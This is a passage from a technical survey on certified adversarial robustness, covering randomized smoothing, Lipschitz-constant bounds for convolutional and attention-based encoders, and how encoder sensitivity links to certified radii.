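The combined margin radius is larger than the standard Φ⁻¹ radius below an averaged score of about 0.9 and smaller above it. Including L in the Φ⁻¹ bound gives the largest radius in every row, but the relative gain falls from 26% at a score of 0.60 to 21% at 0.99. Delattre and colleagues also find that the gain shrinks as the top class's score approaches 1 or as σ grows.

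### Estimated constants for noise-trained networks

The gain also depends on the network's L being small enough. Delattre and colleagues report two figures for each of several CIFAR-10 networks. One is a local estimate, for which they used gradient ascent to search for the steepest change within 0.15 of an image. The other is the product of the layers' constants, which is an upper bound on the global constant. LiResNet is designed to keep this product small, and ResNet-110 is a standard deep network.

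| Training noise σ | LiResNet, local estimate | LiResNet, product bound | ResNet-110, local estimate | ResNet-110, product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 37 | 235 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.12 | 11 | 13 | 27 | 1.0 × 10¹² |
| 0.25 | 7.9 | 9 | 25 | 3.2 × 10¹² |
| 0.50 | 4.8 | 6 | 19 | 9.7 × 10⁹ |
| 1.00 | not reported | not reported | 3.8 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |

Training with noise lowered the local estimates considerably. For ResNet-110, a little noise reduced the estimate from 235 to 27, while the product bound stayed in the billions or higher.

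The local estimates are not proved bounds, because gradient ascent can miss the steepest point in the ball and so underestimate the true constant. Delattre and colleagues state that such estimates cannot be used for certification. Even the exact constant in a ball of radius 0.15 would not satisfy the theorem's condition, because noise at σ = 0.12 on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 6.7, which puts almost every noisy copy far outside that ball.

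A certificate that uses the base model's rate of change needs a proved upper bound on it, such as LiResNet's product bound of 6. With smoothing at σ = 0.12, that bound would enlarge the Φ⁻¹ radius by up to about 8%. ResNet-110's product bound is also valid, but it is so large that it would barely enlarge the radius.

Mistakes in computing these bounds can produce false certificates. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable flaws in the reference implementation of another Lipschitz-based certifier. In one demonstration, the implementation certified 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at a radius of 1.58, although nearly all of them had adversarial examples within that distance. Brau and colleagues also warn that a common method for computing a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping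 it early underestimates the constant and inflates the certified radius.

### The gap between certificates and attacks

Smoothed classifiers usually withstand attacks at distances well beyond their certified radii. Part of the gap must come from the proof, which allows for a base model that changes abruptly even if the real one doesn't. Delattre and colleagues tested how much of the gap the Lipschitz constant might explain.

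They took the LiResNet trained with noise at σ = 0.5 and smoothed it at σ = 0.12. They then compared its certified accuracy under the standard and Lipschitz-adjusted radii with its accuracy under 40 steps of projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small steps towards a misclassification. The Lipschitz-adjusted curve was closer to the accuracy under attack than the standard one was, but a gap remained.

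The adjusted curve isn't a certificate, since it uses estimated constants and a slope bound evaluated only at the input. The accuracy under attack is also uncertain. Delattre and colleagues note that they should ideally have attacked the smoothed classifier directly or used stronger attacks, and that the reported robustness is probably somewhat too high. A better attack would lower this accuracy, which would also narrow the gap. Some of the gap comes from the finite number of noise samples, which lowers the certified radius for any base model.

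The gain from a Lipschitz constant also depends on the noise level used for smoothing. The LiResNet's estimated constant of 4.8 would enlarge the Φ⁻¹ radius by up to about 13% at σ = 0.12, but by less than 1% at the network's training noise level of 0.5. For ResNet-110, with an estimated constant of 19 at the same training noise, the gain would be about 0.05%. Networks are more commonly smoothed at the noise level used in training, where these constants explain almost none of the gap, even if we accept the estimates as true bounds.

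This happens because L must bound the slope at the steepest point in the input space. A few steep regions can give a network a large L even if it changes slowly at almost every noisy copy of the input. A bound on the average slope over the noise might explain more of the gap, but this theorem does not use one.

### Ruling out the linear model with a second noise distribution

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a different additional fact about the base model, namely how often it returns the top class under a second noise distribution. Estimating this frequency requires only more noise samples, not a Lipschitz constant, and a confidence bound computed from those samples is valid for any network, however quickly its output changes.

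Suppose a base model returns class A on 84% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5. The worst case is a linear model whose boundary is 0.5 from the input. At σ = 0.4, that linear model would return A on 89% of copies. If the real base model returns A on 97%, it cannot be the linear one. More of its errors must come from long noise vectors, and the worst case only has to be sought among models that match both percentages. If the second percentage were also 89%, the linear model would still be possible, and the second sample would not increase the certified radius.

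For a perturbation δ, the search minimises the probability of class A around x + δ over all base models with the two observed probabilities. In the standard proof, the worst-case region for class A contains every point where the likelihood ratio between the shifted and the original noise is below a fixed threshold. With two distributions, the threshold becomes λ₁ + λ₂·q/p, where p and q are the densities of the first and second noise distributions at the point, and λ₁ and λ₂ are chosen to match the two probabilities. The boundary of the region therefore no longer has to be flat. Li and colleagues find λ₁ and λ₂ by binary search, check whether class A keeps more than half of the probability, and repeat this for different lengths of δ to find the largest one they can certify. Because sampling gives only an interval for each probability, they use the least favourable pair of values within the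 two intervals.

In principle, one extra distribution is enough to recover the true robust radius of a two-class smoothed classifier. Li and colleagues prove this for a second distribution that covers exactly the region where the base model returns one of the classes. The probabilities then determine the whole region. Nobody knows that region for a neural network, so the result shows what the approach could achieve in the ideal case but cannot be used in practice.

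A second theorem makes a weaker assumption, which Li and colleagues call concentration. The base model must be correct under essentially all Gaussian noise vectors shorter than a length T, which is set so that a fixed share of the noise, such as half, is shorter than T. The smoothing noise must also be a generalized Gaussian, which puts more probability near the centre than an ordinary Gaussian with the same typical length. The second distribution is the same noise cut off at T. If the number of input coordinates d is large enough, the certified l2 radius is then at least 0.02σ√d.

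This radius grows with d. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the formula gives 7.8σ, compared with a limit of about 5σ for Gaussian certificates based on class probabilities alone. Li and colleagues found that a well-trained ImageNet model may satisfy the concentration assumption on a significant share of images, but this is hard to confirm by sampling. Even if all 50,000 samples from the second distribution return the correct class, they establish only that its probability exceeds 0.99986, at 99.9% confidence. In simulations, this small shortfall from 1 removed most of the growth with d, although the radius stayed above the standard one.

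In their main experiments, Li and colleagues used 100,000 samples per image for both methods. The standard certificate used samples from one distribution, while double sampling used half from each of two. The table gives the results for networks trained simply by adding noise to the training images. At each radius, it shows the best result from three noise levels.

| Data set | Radius | Certified accuracy, standard | Certified accuracy, double sampling |
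|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 56.1% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 57.1% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 13.7% | 18.7% |

The gains were larger at the larger radius. Two more elaborate training methods gave similar improvements, for example from 19.1% to 22.6% on ImageNet at radius 2.0. Li and colleagues also compared double sampling with earlier methods that use the size of the smoothed classifier's gradient as extra information. They report that those methods give only marginal improvements and need many samples.

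The CIFAR-10 baseline of 56.1% at radius 0.25 is well above the 39.1% that the 5-Lipschitz network reached with the combined Lipschitz bound. The networks and noise distributions differ, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the certificate. It suggests, however, that restricting the base model to a small Lipschitz constant can lower accuracy by more than the better bound raises it.

Both columns in the table use generalized Gaussian noise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise, with strong training and the standard certificate, gives certified accuracy similar to or slightly higher than that of double sampling. Training may be part of the reason. On an ImageNet model trained with ordinary Gaussian noise but smoothed with the generalized kind, double sampling roughly doubled the certified radius. Training with the generalized noise raised certified accuracy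 overall but reduced this advantage, because it helped the standard certificate more. Li and colleagues suggest that training designed for double sampling could do better, since existing methods were all developed for the standard certificate.

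## How the sensitivity of an encoder is measured

Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, as Delattre and colleagues note, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for large networks. Researchers instead bound it from above, search for steep changes from below, or measure how far the features move on average under noise. For the ResNet-110 trained without noise, the proved upper bound was about 100 million times as large as the steepest change that gradient ascent found, and the true constant lies between the two.

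Most of these measures build on the Jacobian. Let h(x) be the feature vector that the encoder computes for an input x. The Jacobian J(x) is a matrix with one row per feature and one column per input coordinate, and each entry is the rate at which that feature changes with that coordinate. A small shift δ changes the features by approximately J(x)δ. The largest ratio of ‖J(x)δ‖ to ‖δ‖ over all directions of δ is the Jacobian's spectral norm ‖J‖₂, or largest singular value. The encoder's Lipschitz constant on a ball is the largest spectral norm at any point of the ball. The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so it accounts for every direction, not only the steepest.

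In the table, W₁ to W_K are the weight matrices of the layers, ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, E is the average over that noise, and m is the margin.

| Measure | Formula | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_K‖₂ | Once per network, no images needed | Proved upper bound for all inputs |
| Local bound | The same product, with constants valid in one region | At least once per image | Proved upper bound in that region |
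| Largest singular value of J(x) | Largest ‖J(x)u‖ over unit vectors u | Tens of network passes per image | Lower bound on the local constant |
| Largest feature change found by an attack | ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ / ‖δ‖ | Tens to thousands of passes per image | Lower bound on the local constant |
| Mean squared feature change | E‖h(x + ε) − h(x)‖² | One pass per noise sample | Estimate of an average |
| Expected cosine similarity, c | E cos(h(x + ε), h(x)) | One pass per noise sample | Estimate of an average |
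| Gaussian robustness score | (1 + c)/2 | Nothing further once c is known | Estimate of an average |
| Variance of the margin | Var m(x + ε) | One pass per noise sample, with the head | Estimate of an average |

### The product of the layer norms

An encoder is a chain of layers, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. The constant of a linear layer, including a convolution, is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and the activation functions between the linear layers have known constants. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives 1 for ReLU and about 1.13 for GELU. It also corrects the constants for sigmoid, to 1/4, and for softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, to 1/2. Earlier papers used 1 for both. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, using 1 instead of 1/4 inflates the product by a factor of about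 a million.

In a residual network, each block adds the result of its computation to its input. If the computation has Lipschitz constant c, the block has a constant of at most 1 + c. ResNet-110 has 54 blocks. Even if every block had c = 0.5, the product of these bounds would be 1.5⁵⁴, or about 3 billion. The product can therefore reach the billions even if no single layer is very sensitive.

For networks with more complicated branching, Luo and colleagues derive a bound that multiplies the modules' constants along each path from input to output and adds up the products. A chain of 54 residual blocks has 2⁵⁴ paths, but one can also bound each block separately and multiply the results. With the same constant for each module, the two methods give the same number, because expanding the product gives one term for each path. Luo and colleagues describe the second method as significantly tighter,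 but that requires a better bound for a whole block.

The product of the layers' spectral norms can overestimate the encoder's sensitivity because it describes the worst case, in which each layer stretches most in exactly the direction that the previous one stretched most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first coordinate by 3 and its second by 0.5, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 3, so the product is 9, but together they multiply both coordinates by only 1.5.

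### The problem with attention layers

Many pretrained image encoders are vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts the image into patches, often 196, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and passes the tokens through a series of attention layers. In an attention layer, the output for each token is a weighted average of all the tokens. The layer computes the weights by multiplying pairs of tokens to get scores and applying softmax to the scores. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant.

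A two-token example shows why self-attention can be arbitrarily sensitive to its input. Each token is a single number, 0 for the first and t for the second, and the score of a pair is its product. Both scores for the first token are 0, so the two weights are one half each and the first token's output is t/2. If the first token increases by a tiny amount s, the score for the second token rises by st. This shifts st/4 of the weight from the first token to the second, which adds st²/4 to the output, and the change in the first token itself adds s/2. The slope is therefore 1/2 + t²/4, which is 1.5 at t = 2 and 25.5 at t = 10, and grows without limit as t increases.

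Most ViTs apply layer normalisation before each attention layer. This rescales every token to a standard size, which keeps t bounded. However, layer normalisation divides by the spread of the values within a token, and Brau and colleagues point out that its gain diverges as that spread vanishes. Implementations usually add a small constant such as 10⁻⁶ to the variance, which limits the gain to about 1,000. The encoder then has a finite global constant, but a product with dozens of factors of this size is too large to be useful for certification.

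Another option is to change the attention layer. Kim and colleagues propose L2 attention, which scores each pair of tokens by their negative squared distance and has a finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues report that this constant increases with the number of tokens, and they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Pretrained encoders would also need retraining to use L2 attention.

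### Bounds that hold near one image

A local bound covers only the inputs in a chosen region, so its constant can be smaller. In a ReLU network, for example, a unit whose input stays negative throughout the region outputs zero there. Deleting that unit from the weight matrices can lower their norms but cannot raise them. The improvement shrinks as the region grows, and few units are likely to keep the same sign throughout a ball large enough to contain the noisy copies used in smoothing.

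Local bounds on the Lipschitz constant of attention assume a limit on the size of the tokens. With N tokens, a 2024 bound by Hu and colleagues grows as N(N + 1), which is 38,612 for a ViT with 196 tokens. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proves a bound that grows only as √N, which is 14 for the same ViT. The measured constant did grow as √N on inputs constructed to be difficult, so the bound has the right growth rate for the worst case. On ordinary text in the language models BERT and GPT-2, the constant grew more slowly, as the fourth root of N, so the bound is loose for typical text.

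Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, obtain a smaller bound by using the attention weights as well. For one attention unit, they prove that the spectral norm of the Jacobian is at most

‖W_V‖₂ ( ‖P‖₂ + 2‖X‖₂² ‖A‖₂ max_i ‖M(P_i)‖₂ ).

X is the matrix of tokens, P the matrix of attention weights, A the matrix that produces the scores, and W_V the matrix that transforms the tokens before averaging. M(P_i) is the Jacobian of softmax for token i, and its norm never exceeds 1/2. The norm is 1/2 when the attention is split equally between two tokens, 0.18 when it is split 0.9 to 0.1, and 1/196 when it is even over 196 tokens. The term that grows with the square of the token size is therefore small when the attention is highly concentrated or nearly even. But concentration can raise the other term, because ‖P‖₂ is 1 for even attention and reaches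 √N when all N tokens attend to the same one.

Yudin and colleagues compared the bounds on ViT-L, a large vision transformer, using 5,000 ImageNet images, and theirs was the tightest across all layers. In a separate comparison, their formula for the softmax norm had a mean relative error of 3.5%, against 85% for a formula from *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025). Nair also checked the limit of 1/2 on three ViTs with 86 to 632 million parameters. The largest value across all layers, tokens and 100 images was below 1/2 on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

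These results improve the bound for a single layer at a single set of tokens. A proof for a ball needs the largest value anywhere in the ball. A proof for the whole encoder still has to combine the layers' bounds, which again means assuming the worst case, where the layers' most sensitive directions align.

### Searching for the steepest direction

Power iteration finds the largest singular value of the Jacobian at one input as follows.

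1. Pick a random unit vector u in the input space.
2. Compute J(x)u. Its length is the current estimate.
3. Multiply J(x)u by the transpose of J(x), which gives a new direction in the input space.
4. Rescale this direction to length 1, use it as the new u, and repeat.

Each round turns u further towards the direction that the encoder stretches most. If J multiplies one coordinate by 3 and the other by 0.5, starting with u halfway between the two axes gives an estimate of 2.15, and one round raises it to 2.999. The estimate converges more slowly when the two largest singular values are close together.

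*Conditioning Matters* (2026), which applies the method to image-generating diffusion models, notes that automatic differentiation computes both products without forming the Jacobian. This saves a lot of computation for image encoders too. With 768 features and a 224 by 224 colour image, the Jacobian has about 116 million entries, and computing them all takes 768 backward passes, while 20 rounds of power iteration need only 20 products of each kind.

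Each value from power iteration is a slope the encoder has at the input, so it is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant of any region around that input. *Conditioning Matters* reports the 95th percentile of these values as an empirical Lipschitz constant, to exclude rare numerical spikes. This percentile is sensible for describing typical behaviour, but a worst-case guarantee depends on the top 5% of values, which it excludes.

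Yudin and colleagues used power iteration to measure the slope of a complete ViT-B, a smaller model fine-tuned from an ImageNet checkpoint, at every clean CIFAR-100 test image. A training penalty on the softmax norm lowered these slopes considerably. Accuracy rose from 27.5% to 32.6% under a four-step gradient attack that could change each coordinate by up to 2/255, but only from 2.1% to 3.6% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks.

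An attack measures the effect of larger perturbations. It uses gradient ascent to find a perturbation δ that maximises ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖, and shortens δ after each step if it exceeds the permitted length. The search must start from a random δ because the squared change has zero gradient at δ = 0. Dividing the largest change found by the length of δ gives another lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, and how tight it is depends on the attack. *Feature-Space Smoothing* tested a CLIP encoder with an added denoiser, using perturbations of l2 length 4. The cosine similarity fell to 0.5 or below on 1.2% of images with fixed attack steps and on 41.8% with adaptive ones.

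Comparing x with one randomly perturbed copy takes much less computation, but in high dimensions it can miss almost all of the sensitivity. If an encoder has a slope of 3 along one direction of a 224 by 224 colour image and zero slope along every perpendicular direction, the slope along a random direction is typically 3/388, or about 0.008.

Even carefully chosen pairs can give values that are too low. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a local Lipschitz constant from a perturbed pair and rejects inputs whose margin is small compared with that constant times the permitted perturbation. On a pretrained ViT-B/16, the method detected all the tested ImageNet attacks of length up to 0.1 while rejecting 3.6% of clean images. On a CIFAR-10 network, it again rejected every tested attack,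 but the estimated constant was large enough to prove the rejection in only 62% to 82% of cases. Taking the largest of several estimates raised this share by up to 34.8 percentage points, but it also caused more false alarms and required more computation.

### Averages over Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so an average over it counts every direction equally. When σ is small, the feature change h(x + ε) − h(x) is close to J(x)ε. Each feature then changes by a weighted sum of independent noise values, and the variance of that sum is σ² times the sum of the squared entries in the feature's row of the Jacobian. Adding up the rows gives

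E‖h(x + ε) − h(x)‖² ≈ σ²‖J(x)‖_F².

To estimate the left side, a researcher runs the encoder on many noisy copies of an input and averages the squared changes in its output. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, and with 768 features it can be up to 28 times as large. So a high average can come from high sensitivity in one direction or moderate sensitivity in many.

The approximation can be far off at the noise levels used for smoothing. For example, the feature tanh(10x) has a slope of 10 at x = 0, so at σ = 0.5 the formula gives a typical change of 5. But the feature stays between −1 and 1, so it cannot move by more than 1 from its value at x = 0. Sampling at the noise level of interest avoids this error.

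If the features have length 1, the squared distance between two of them equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. The mean squared change is therefore 2 − 2c, where c is the expected cosine similarity, and the Gaussian robustness score is

(1 + c)/2 = 1 − (mean squared change)/4.

For example, when c = 0.8, the mean squared change is 0.4 and the score is 0.9. The three measures contain the same information in this case, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

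*Feature-Space Smoothing* estimates the score from 10,000 noisy copies per image. Each copy contributes a value between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the true score is no more than 0.019 below the observed average with 99.9% confidence. This guarantee applies to an average, and the worst-case guarantee derived from the score holds only for features averaged over the noise.

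Both the mean squared change and the score use the clean features as their reference point, which can mislead. The mean squared change is the sum of two parts:

E‖h(x + ε) − h(x)‖² = ‖h̄ − h(x)‖² + E‖h(x + ε) − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average feature vector under noise. The first part is a shift that all the noisy copies share, and the second is their spread around the new position. Suppose that noise moves the features of every cat photograph to nearly the same place, at a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the clean features. The score is only 0.65, but a head trained on noisy images could still recognise the cats almost every time. Conversely, an encoder that returns the same features for every image has a perfect score of 1 and is useless.

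The variance of the margin avoids this problem by including the head. For two classes and a linear head, the margin is m(x) = w·h(x) + b, where w is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. For small σ, its variance under noise is close to σ²‖J(x)ᵀw‖², where J(x)ᵀw is the gradient of the margin with respect to the input and takes one backward pass to compute. At larger noise levels, the variance can be estimated from the margins of noisy copies of the input. If these margins are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, then p_A = Φ(μ/s), so the mean matters as much as the variance. With more than two classes, each competing class has its own margin.

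### Why encoders need a common scale

Suppose we multiply all of an encoder's features by 100 and divide the weights of its linear head by 100. Every class score stays the same, and so do the predictions, p_A and the certified radius. But the encoder's Lipschitz constant becomes 100 times as large, and its mean squared feature change becomes 10,000 times as large. These raw numbers therefore can't be used to compare two encoders.

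A common remedy is to scale every feature vector to length 1. *LoCA* (2026), a paper on encoders for geographic locations, notes that this scaling has a slope of 1/‖u‖ at a feature vector u. An encoder with a spectral norm of 60 and features of length 20 thus has a spectral norm of at most 3 after scaling. The slope has no upper limit near u = 0, so a bound for the scaled encoder requires a minimum feature length. If every feature vector has a length of at least 0.1, scaling multiplies the Lipschitz constant by at most 10.

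The input also needs a common scale. Many encoders first divide each pixel value by a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, which multiplies their sensitivity to the original pixels by about 4. A measurement that starts after this step is too low by that factor. Yudin and colleagues removed the layer that turns patches into tokens before computing the Jacobian norm of their ViT-B, so their values describe sensitivity to changes in the tokens rather than the pixels.

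Scaling feature vectors to unit length removes differences in their overall size, but not differences in the relative scale of individual features. Doubling one feature and halving its weight in the head leaves every prediction unchanged, but it changes the cosine similarities and usually the encoder's Lipschitz constant.

### Two encoders with the same sensitivity

A small example shows how much these differences can matter. Encoder 1 multiplies the first of two input coordinates by 3 and the second by 0.5, so its matrix is diag(3, 0.5). Encoder 2 has the matrix diag(0.5, 3). Both use a head that reads only the second feature, returning class A when it is positive and class B otherwise. The margin is the value of that feature. Encoder 1 maps the input (0, 2) to the features (0, 1), and Encoder 2 maps (0, 1/3) to the same features, so the margin is 1 in both cases.

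To change the prediction, an attacker has to reduce the second feature from 1 to 0. With Encoder 1, this feature changes at a rate of 0.5, so the attacker has to move the input by 1/0.5 = 2. With Encoder 2, the rate is 3, so moving the input by 1/3 is enough.

| Quantity | Encoder 1, diag(3, 0.5) | Encoder 2, diag(0.5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 3 | 3 |
| Average (root mean square) feature change | 3.04σ | 3.04σ |
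| Gaussian robustness score at σ = 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| Gaussian robustness score at σ = 1 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Standard deviation of the margin | 0.5σ | 3σ |
| Top-class probability at σ = 1 | 0.977 | 0.631 |
| True radius | 2 | 1/3 |

Encoders 1 and 2 have the same spectral norm and the same average feature change, although Encoder 1's radius is six times as large. The average feature change is √(3² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.04 whichever coordinate has the larger factor. Dividing the margin by the spectral norm gives 1/3 for both encoders, which is the exact radius for Encoder 2 but one sixth of the radius for Encoder 1.

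At σ = 0.1, the Gaussian robustness score ranks the encoders in the wrong order. Noise in Encoder 1 mostly turns the feature vector sideways, which lowers the cosine similarity but doesn't affect the head's output. Noise in Encoder 2 mostly changes the vector's length, which doesn't affect cosine similarity unless the noise is large enough to reverse the vector and flip the prediction. At σ = 1, such reversals are common and the score ranks the encoders correctly.

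The margin's standard deviation ranks the encoders correctly at every noise level because it measures only the feature changes that the head uses. Dividing the margin by the length of its gradient, which is 0.5 for one encoder and 3 for the other, gives the true radii of 2 and 1/3. Rescaling the features and adjusting the head to match leaves this ratio unchanged, so the ratio needs no normalisation.

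Robustness therefore depends on an encoder's sensitivity along the directions that the head uses. A linear head for ten classes compares them along at most nine independent directions, so with 768 features it ignores at least 759 directions of the feature space. The encoder can be very sensitive along all of those without affecting the predictions. The directions that the head uses also depend on the task, so the same pretrained encoder can be robust with one head and fragile with another. In a deep encoder, the gradient of the margin also changes from point to point, so one measurement at the clean image is not enough.

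## Bounds that link encoder sensitivity to the certified radius

Several proofs combine an encoder's sensitivity with the head's margin to give a certified radius. They use different measures of sensitivity, and some guarantee only that the features stay near their original position, which does not always ensure that the prediction stays the same.

| Bound | Where the noise goes | What it assumes about the encoder | What it certifies |
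|---|---|---|---|
| Margin over Lipschitz constant | Input | A proved global Lipschitz constant | Prediction |
| Cosine bound from the Gaussian robustness score | Input | Features of length 1 | Feature, and the prediction if the head uses cosine similarity |
| Lipschitz constant of the averaged features | Input | Features of length 1 | Feature, and the prediction if the head picks the nearest class vector |
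| Feature radius divided by a Lipschitz constant | Features | A proved global Lipschitz constant | Both |
| Feature radius converted for each image | Features, or no noise | Known weights, so that one can bound each feature near the image | Both |

### The margin divided by the sensitivity

Suppose the encoder h has Lipschitz constant L and a linear head gives class k the score w_k·h(x) + b_k. Class A then leads class k by (w_A − w_k)·h(x) + b_A − b_k. Moving the input a distance t moves the features by at most Lt, which changes this lead by at most Lt‖w_A − w_k‖. If v is the largest value of ‖w_A − w_k‖ over the other classes, then the margin of class A, its lead over its closest competitor, changes by at most Lvt.

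Let M be the median margin of class A over the noisy copies of x, and suppose M is positive. At least half of these copies have a margin of M or more. The margin is still positive at any point closer than M/(Lv) to one of them, so the base model returns A there.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a result from the 1970s, gives a lower limit on how much of the cloud lies that close. Take any region that holds at least half of the cloud and extend it by a distance t in every direction. The extended region holds a share of at least Φ(t/σ). The worst case is a half-space whose boundary passes through the centre of the cloud, for which the share is exactly Φ(t/σ). Setting t = M/(Lv) gives

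p_A ≥ Φ( M / (σLv) ),

and putting this into σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the radius of Cohen and colleagues, gives

R ≥ M / (Lv).

With L = 2, v = 1 and M = 0.6, class A wins at least 73% of the votes at σ = 0.5, and the certified radius is at least 0.3. If the median margin were also 0.6 at σ = 0.25, class A would win at least 88% of the votes, and the lower limit on the radius would again be 0.3. The noise level affects this limit only through M and otherwise cancels out, as it does for a linear base model.

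The product Lv avoids the scaling problem of L alone, because rescaling the features and adjusting the head to match multiplies L by some factor and divides v by the same factor.

If the head uses the features as class scores, then v = √2 and the bound becomes M/(√2L). This is the margin radius computed with the median margin M instead of the clean margin. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives the same formula for a smoothed classifier, with that classifier's own margin in place of M. Even without noise, the base model has a certified radius of its clean margin divided by Lv, so smoothing improves this guarantee only if it raises the margin.

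### Why the measured radius is often larger

M/(Lv) is a lower bound on the certified radius. If the base model in the example returns class A on 99% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.5, its certified radius is 1.16, nearly four times the bound of 0.3. The bound equals the certified radius only if the margin falls at the maximum rate, Lv, in the same direction across all the noisy copies. Of the two small encoders compared earlier, Encoder 2 meets this condition, so its bound of 1/3 is exact. Encoder 1 has the same bound but a true radius of 2, because its head uses the less sensitive feature.

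Using a single v for all classes also loosens the bound. Suppose class A typically leads a similar class by 0.6, with ‖w_A − w_k‖ = 0.5, and a very different class by 3, with ‖w_A − w_k‖ = 2. At L = 2, the formula divides the smaller lead by the larger norm and gives a floor of 0.15. Dividing each lead by its own norm and then taking the smallest result gives a floor of about 0.6. The same proof works for this version.

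The lower bound on the radius is usually loose mainly because of L, since a valid bound requires a proved upper bound on L. For the ResNet-110 trained with noise at σ = 0.5, the product of the layer constants was 9.7 × 10⁹. With that value, even a median margin of 10 would give a lower bound of only 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The radius could still be 1 or more, because a large L does not prevent p_A from being high.

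Measuring p_A is therefore usually better than predicting it from L. When a good bound on L exists, one can use it together with the measured p_A. Delattre and colleagues show that adding a Lipschitz constraint never reduces the Φ⁻¹ radius.

### A stable encoder must still separate the classes

The encoder with the smallest L is not necessarily the best, even though L is in the denominator of the lower bound M/(Lv). An encoder with L = 0 gives a classifier that returns the same class for every input. Its radius is unlimited, but it is right only 10% of the time on a test set with ten equally common classes. For the other 90% of inputs, the true class never has a positive margin, so the bound cannot certify the correct answer.

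Moving the encoder part of the way towards a constant has the same problem. Halving every feature, along with the constants b_k in the head, halves both L and M, so the floor does not change. The floor rises only if sensitivity falls by a larger factor than the margin.

There is also a limit on how far it can fall. Suppose that two inputs of different classes, A and B, lie a distance D apart, and that the base model classifies them correctly with margins m and m′. Between the first input and the second, the lead of A over B changes from at least m to at most −m′. The encoder must therefore have

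L ≥ (m + m′) / (vD).

With v = 1, D = 4 and two margins of 0.6, L must be at least 0.3. If L is smaller, at least one of the two margins must be below 0.6. The same inequality shows that the floors of the two inputs cannot add up to more than D, as expected, since their certified balls cannot overlap.

### From the Gaussian robustness score to a feature guarantee

*Feature-Space Smoothing* replaces the worst-case constant L with an average, the Gaussian robustness score S. The encoder h scales every feature vector to length 1, and the smoothed encoder ĥ returns the average feature vector over the noise. For every input x′ within a distance r of x, the theorem states that

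cos( ĥ(x′), h(x) ) ≥ 2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ ) − 1,

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) > r/σ, which makes the right side positive. The bound compares the averaged features of the altered input with the ordinary features of the clean one.

The proof applies the Lipschitz property of Gaussian averages to a similarity score:

1. Hold the clean feature vector h(x) fixed. For any input z, let q(z) = (1 + h(z)·h(x))/2. Both vectors have length 1, so q(z) lies between 0 and 1.
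2. The average of q over the noise around x is S. Since Φ⁻¹ of such an average changes by at most r/σ when the input moves by r, the average of q around x′ is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ).
3. The average of a dot product with a fixed vector is the dot product with the average. The average of q around x′ therefore equals (1 + ĥ(x′)·h(x))/2, so ĥ(x′)·h(x) is at least 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) − 1.
4. An average of vectors of length 1 has a length of at most 1. Dividing a positive dot product by that length can only increase it, so the cosine is at least as large as the dot product.

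The proof works even for a discontinuous encoder, since the lemma behind the second step requires only measurability, as Brau and colleagues point out.

As an example, take σ = 0.25 and a mean cosine of 0.90 between the clean and noisy features. Then S = 0.95 and Φ⁻¹(S) = 1.645. After a perturbation of length 0.1 the certified cosine is 0.79, and after one of length 0.2 it is 0.60. It reaches 0.5 when Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ has fallen to Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.674, which happens at

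r = 0.25 × (1.645 − 0.674) ≈ 0.24.

Beyond a length of 0.41 the theorem gives no guarantee.

The worst case in the proof is an encoder that returns h(x) on one side of a hyperplane and −h(x) on the other. Real encoders rarely produce opposite features, and some architectures cannot. If the encoder ends in a ReLU, no feature is negative, so the cosine between two feature vectors is never below 0. The lemma then applies to the cosine itself instead of the rescaled score. The certified cosine becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.90) − r/σ), which stays above 0.5 for perturbations up to length 0.32 instead of 0.24.

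The last step of the proof also loosens the bound. If the noisy features scatter, their average has length less than 1, so the true cosine is larger than the dot product. For example, if the dot product is 0.90 and the average has length 0.92, the true cosine is about 0.98.

### From the feature guarantee to a top-1 match

What a cosine of 0.5 implies for the prediction depends on the decision being made, so *Feature-Space Smoothing* derives the cosine that a particular decision requires. Its main case is image–text retrieval, in which a model such as CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, compares an image's feature vector with those of many candidate captions and returns the caption with the highest cosine similarity.

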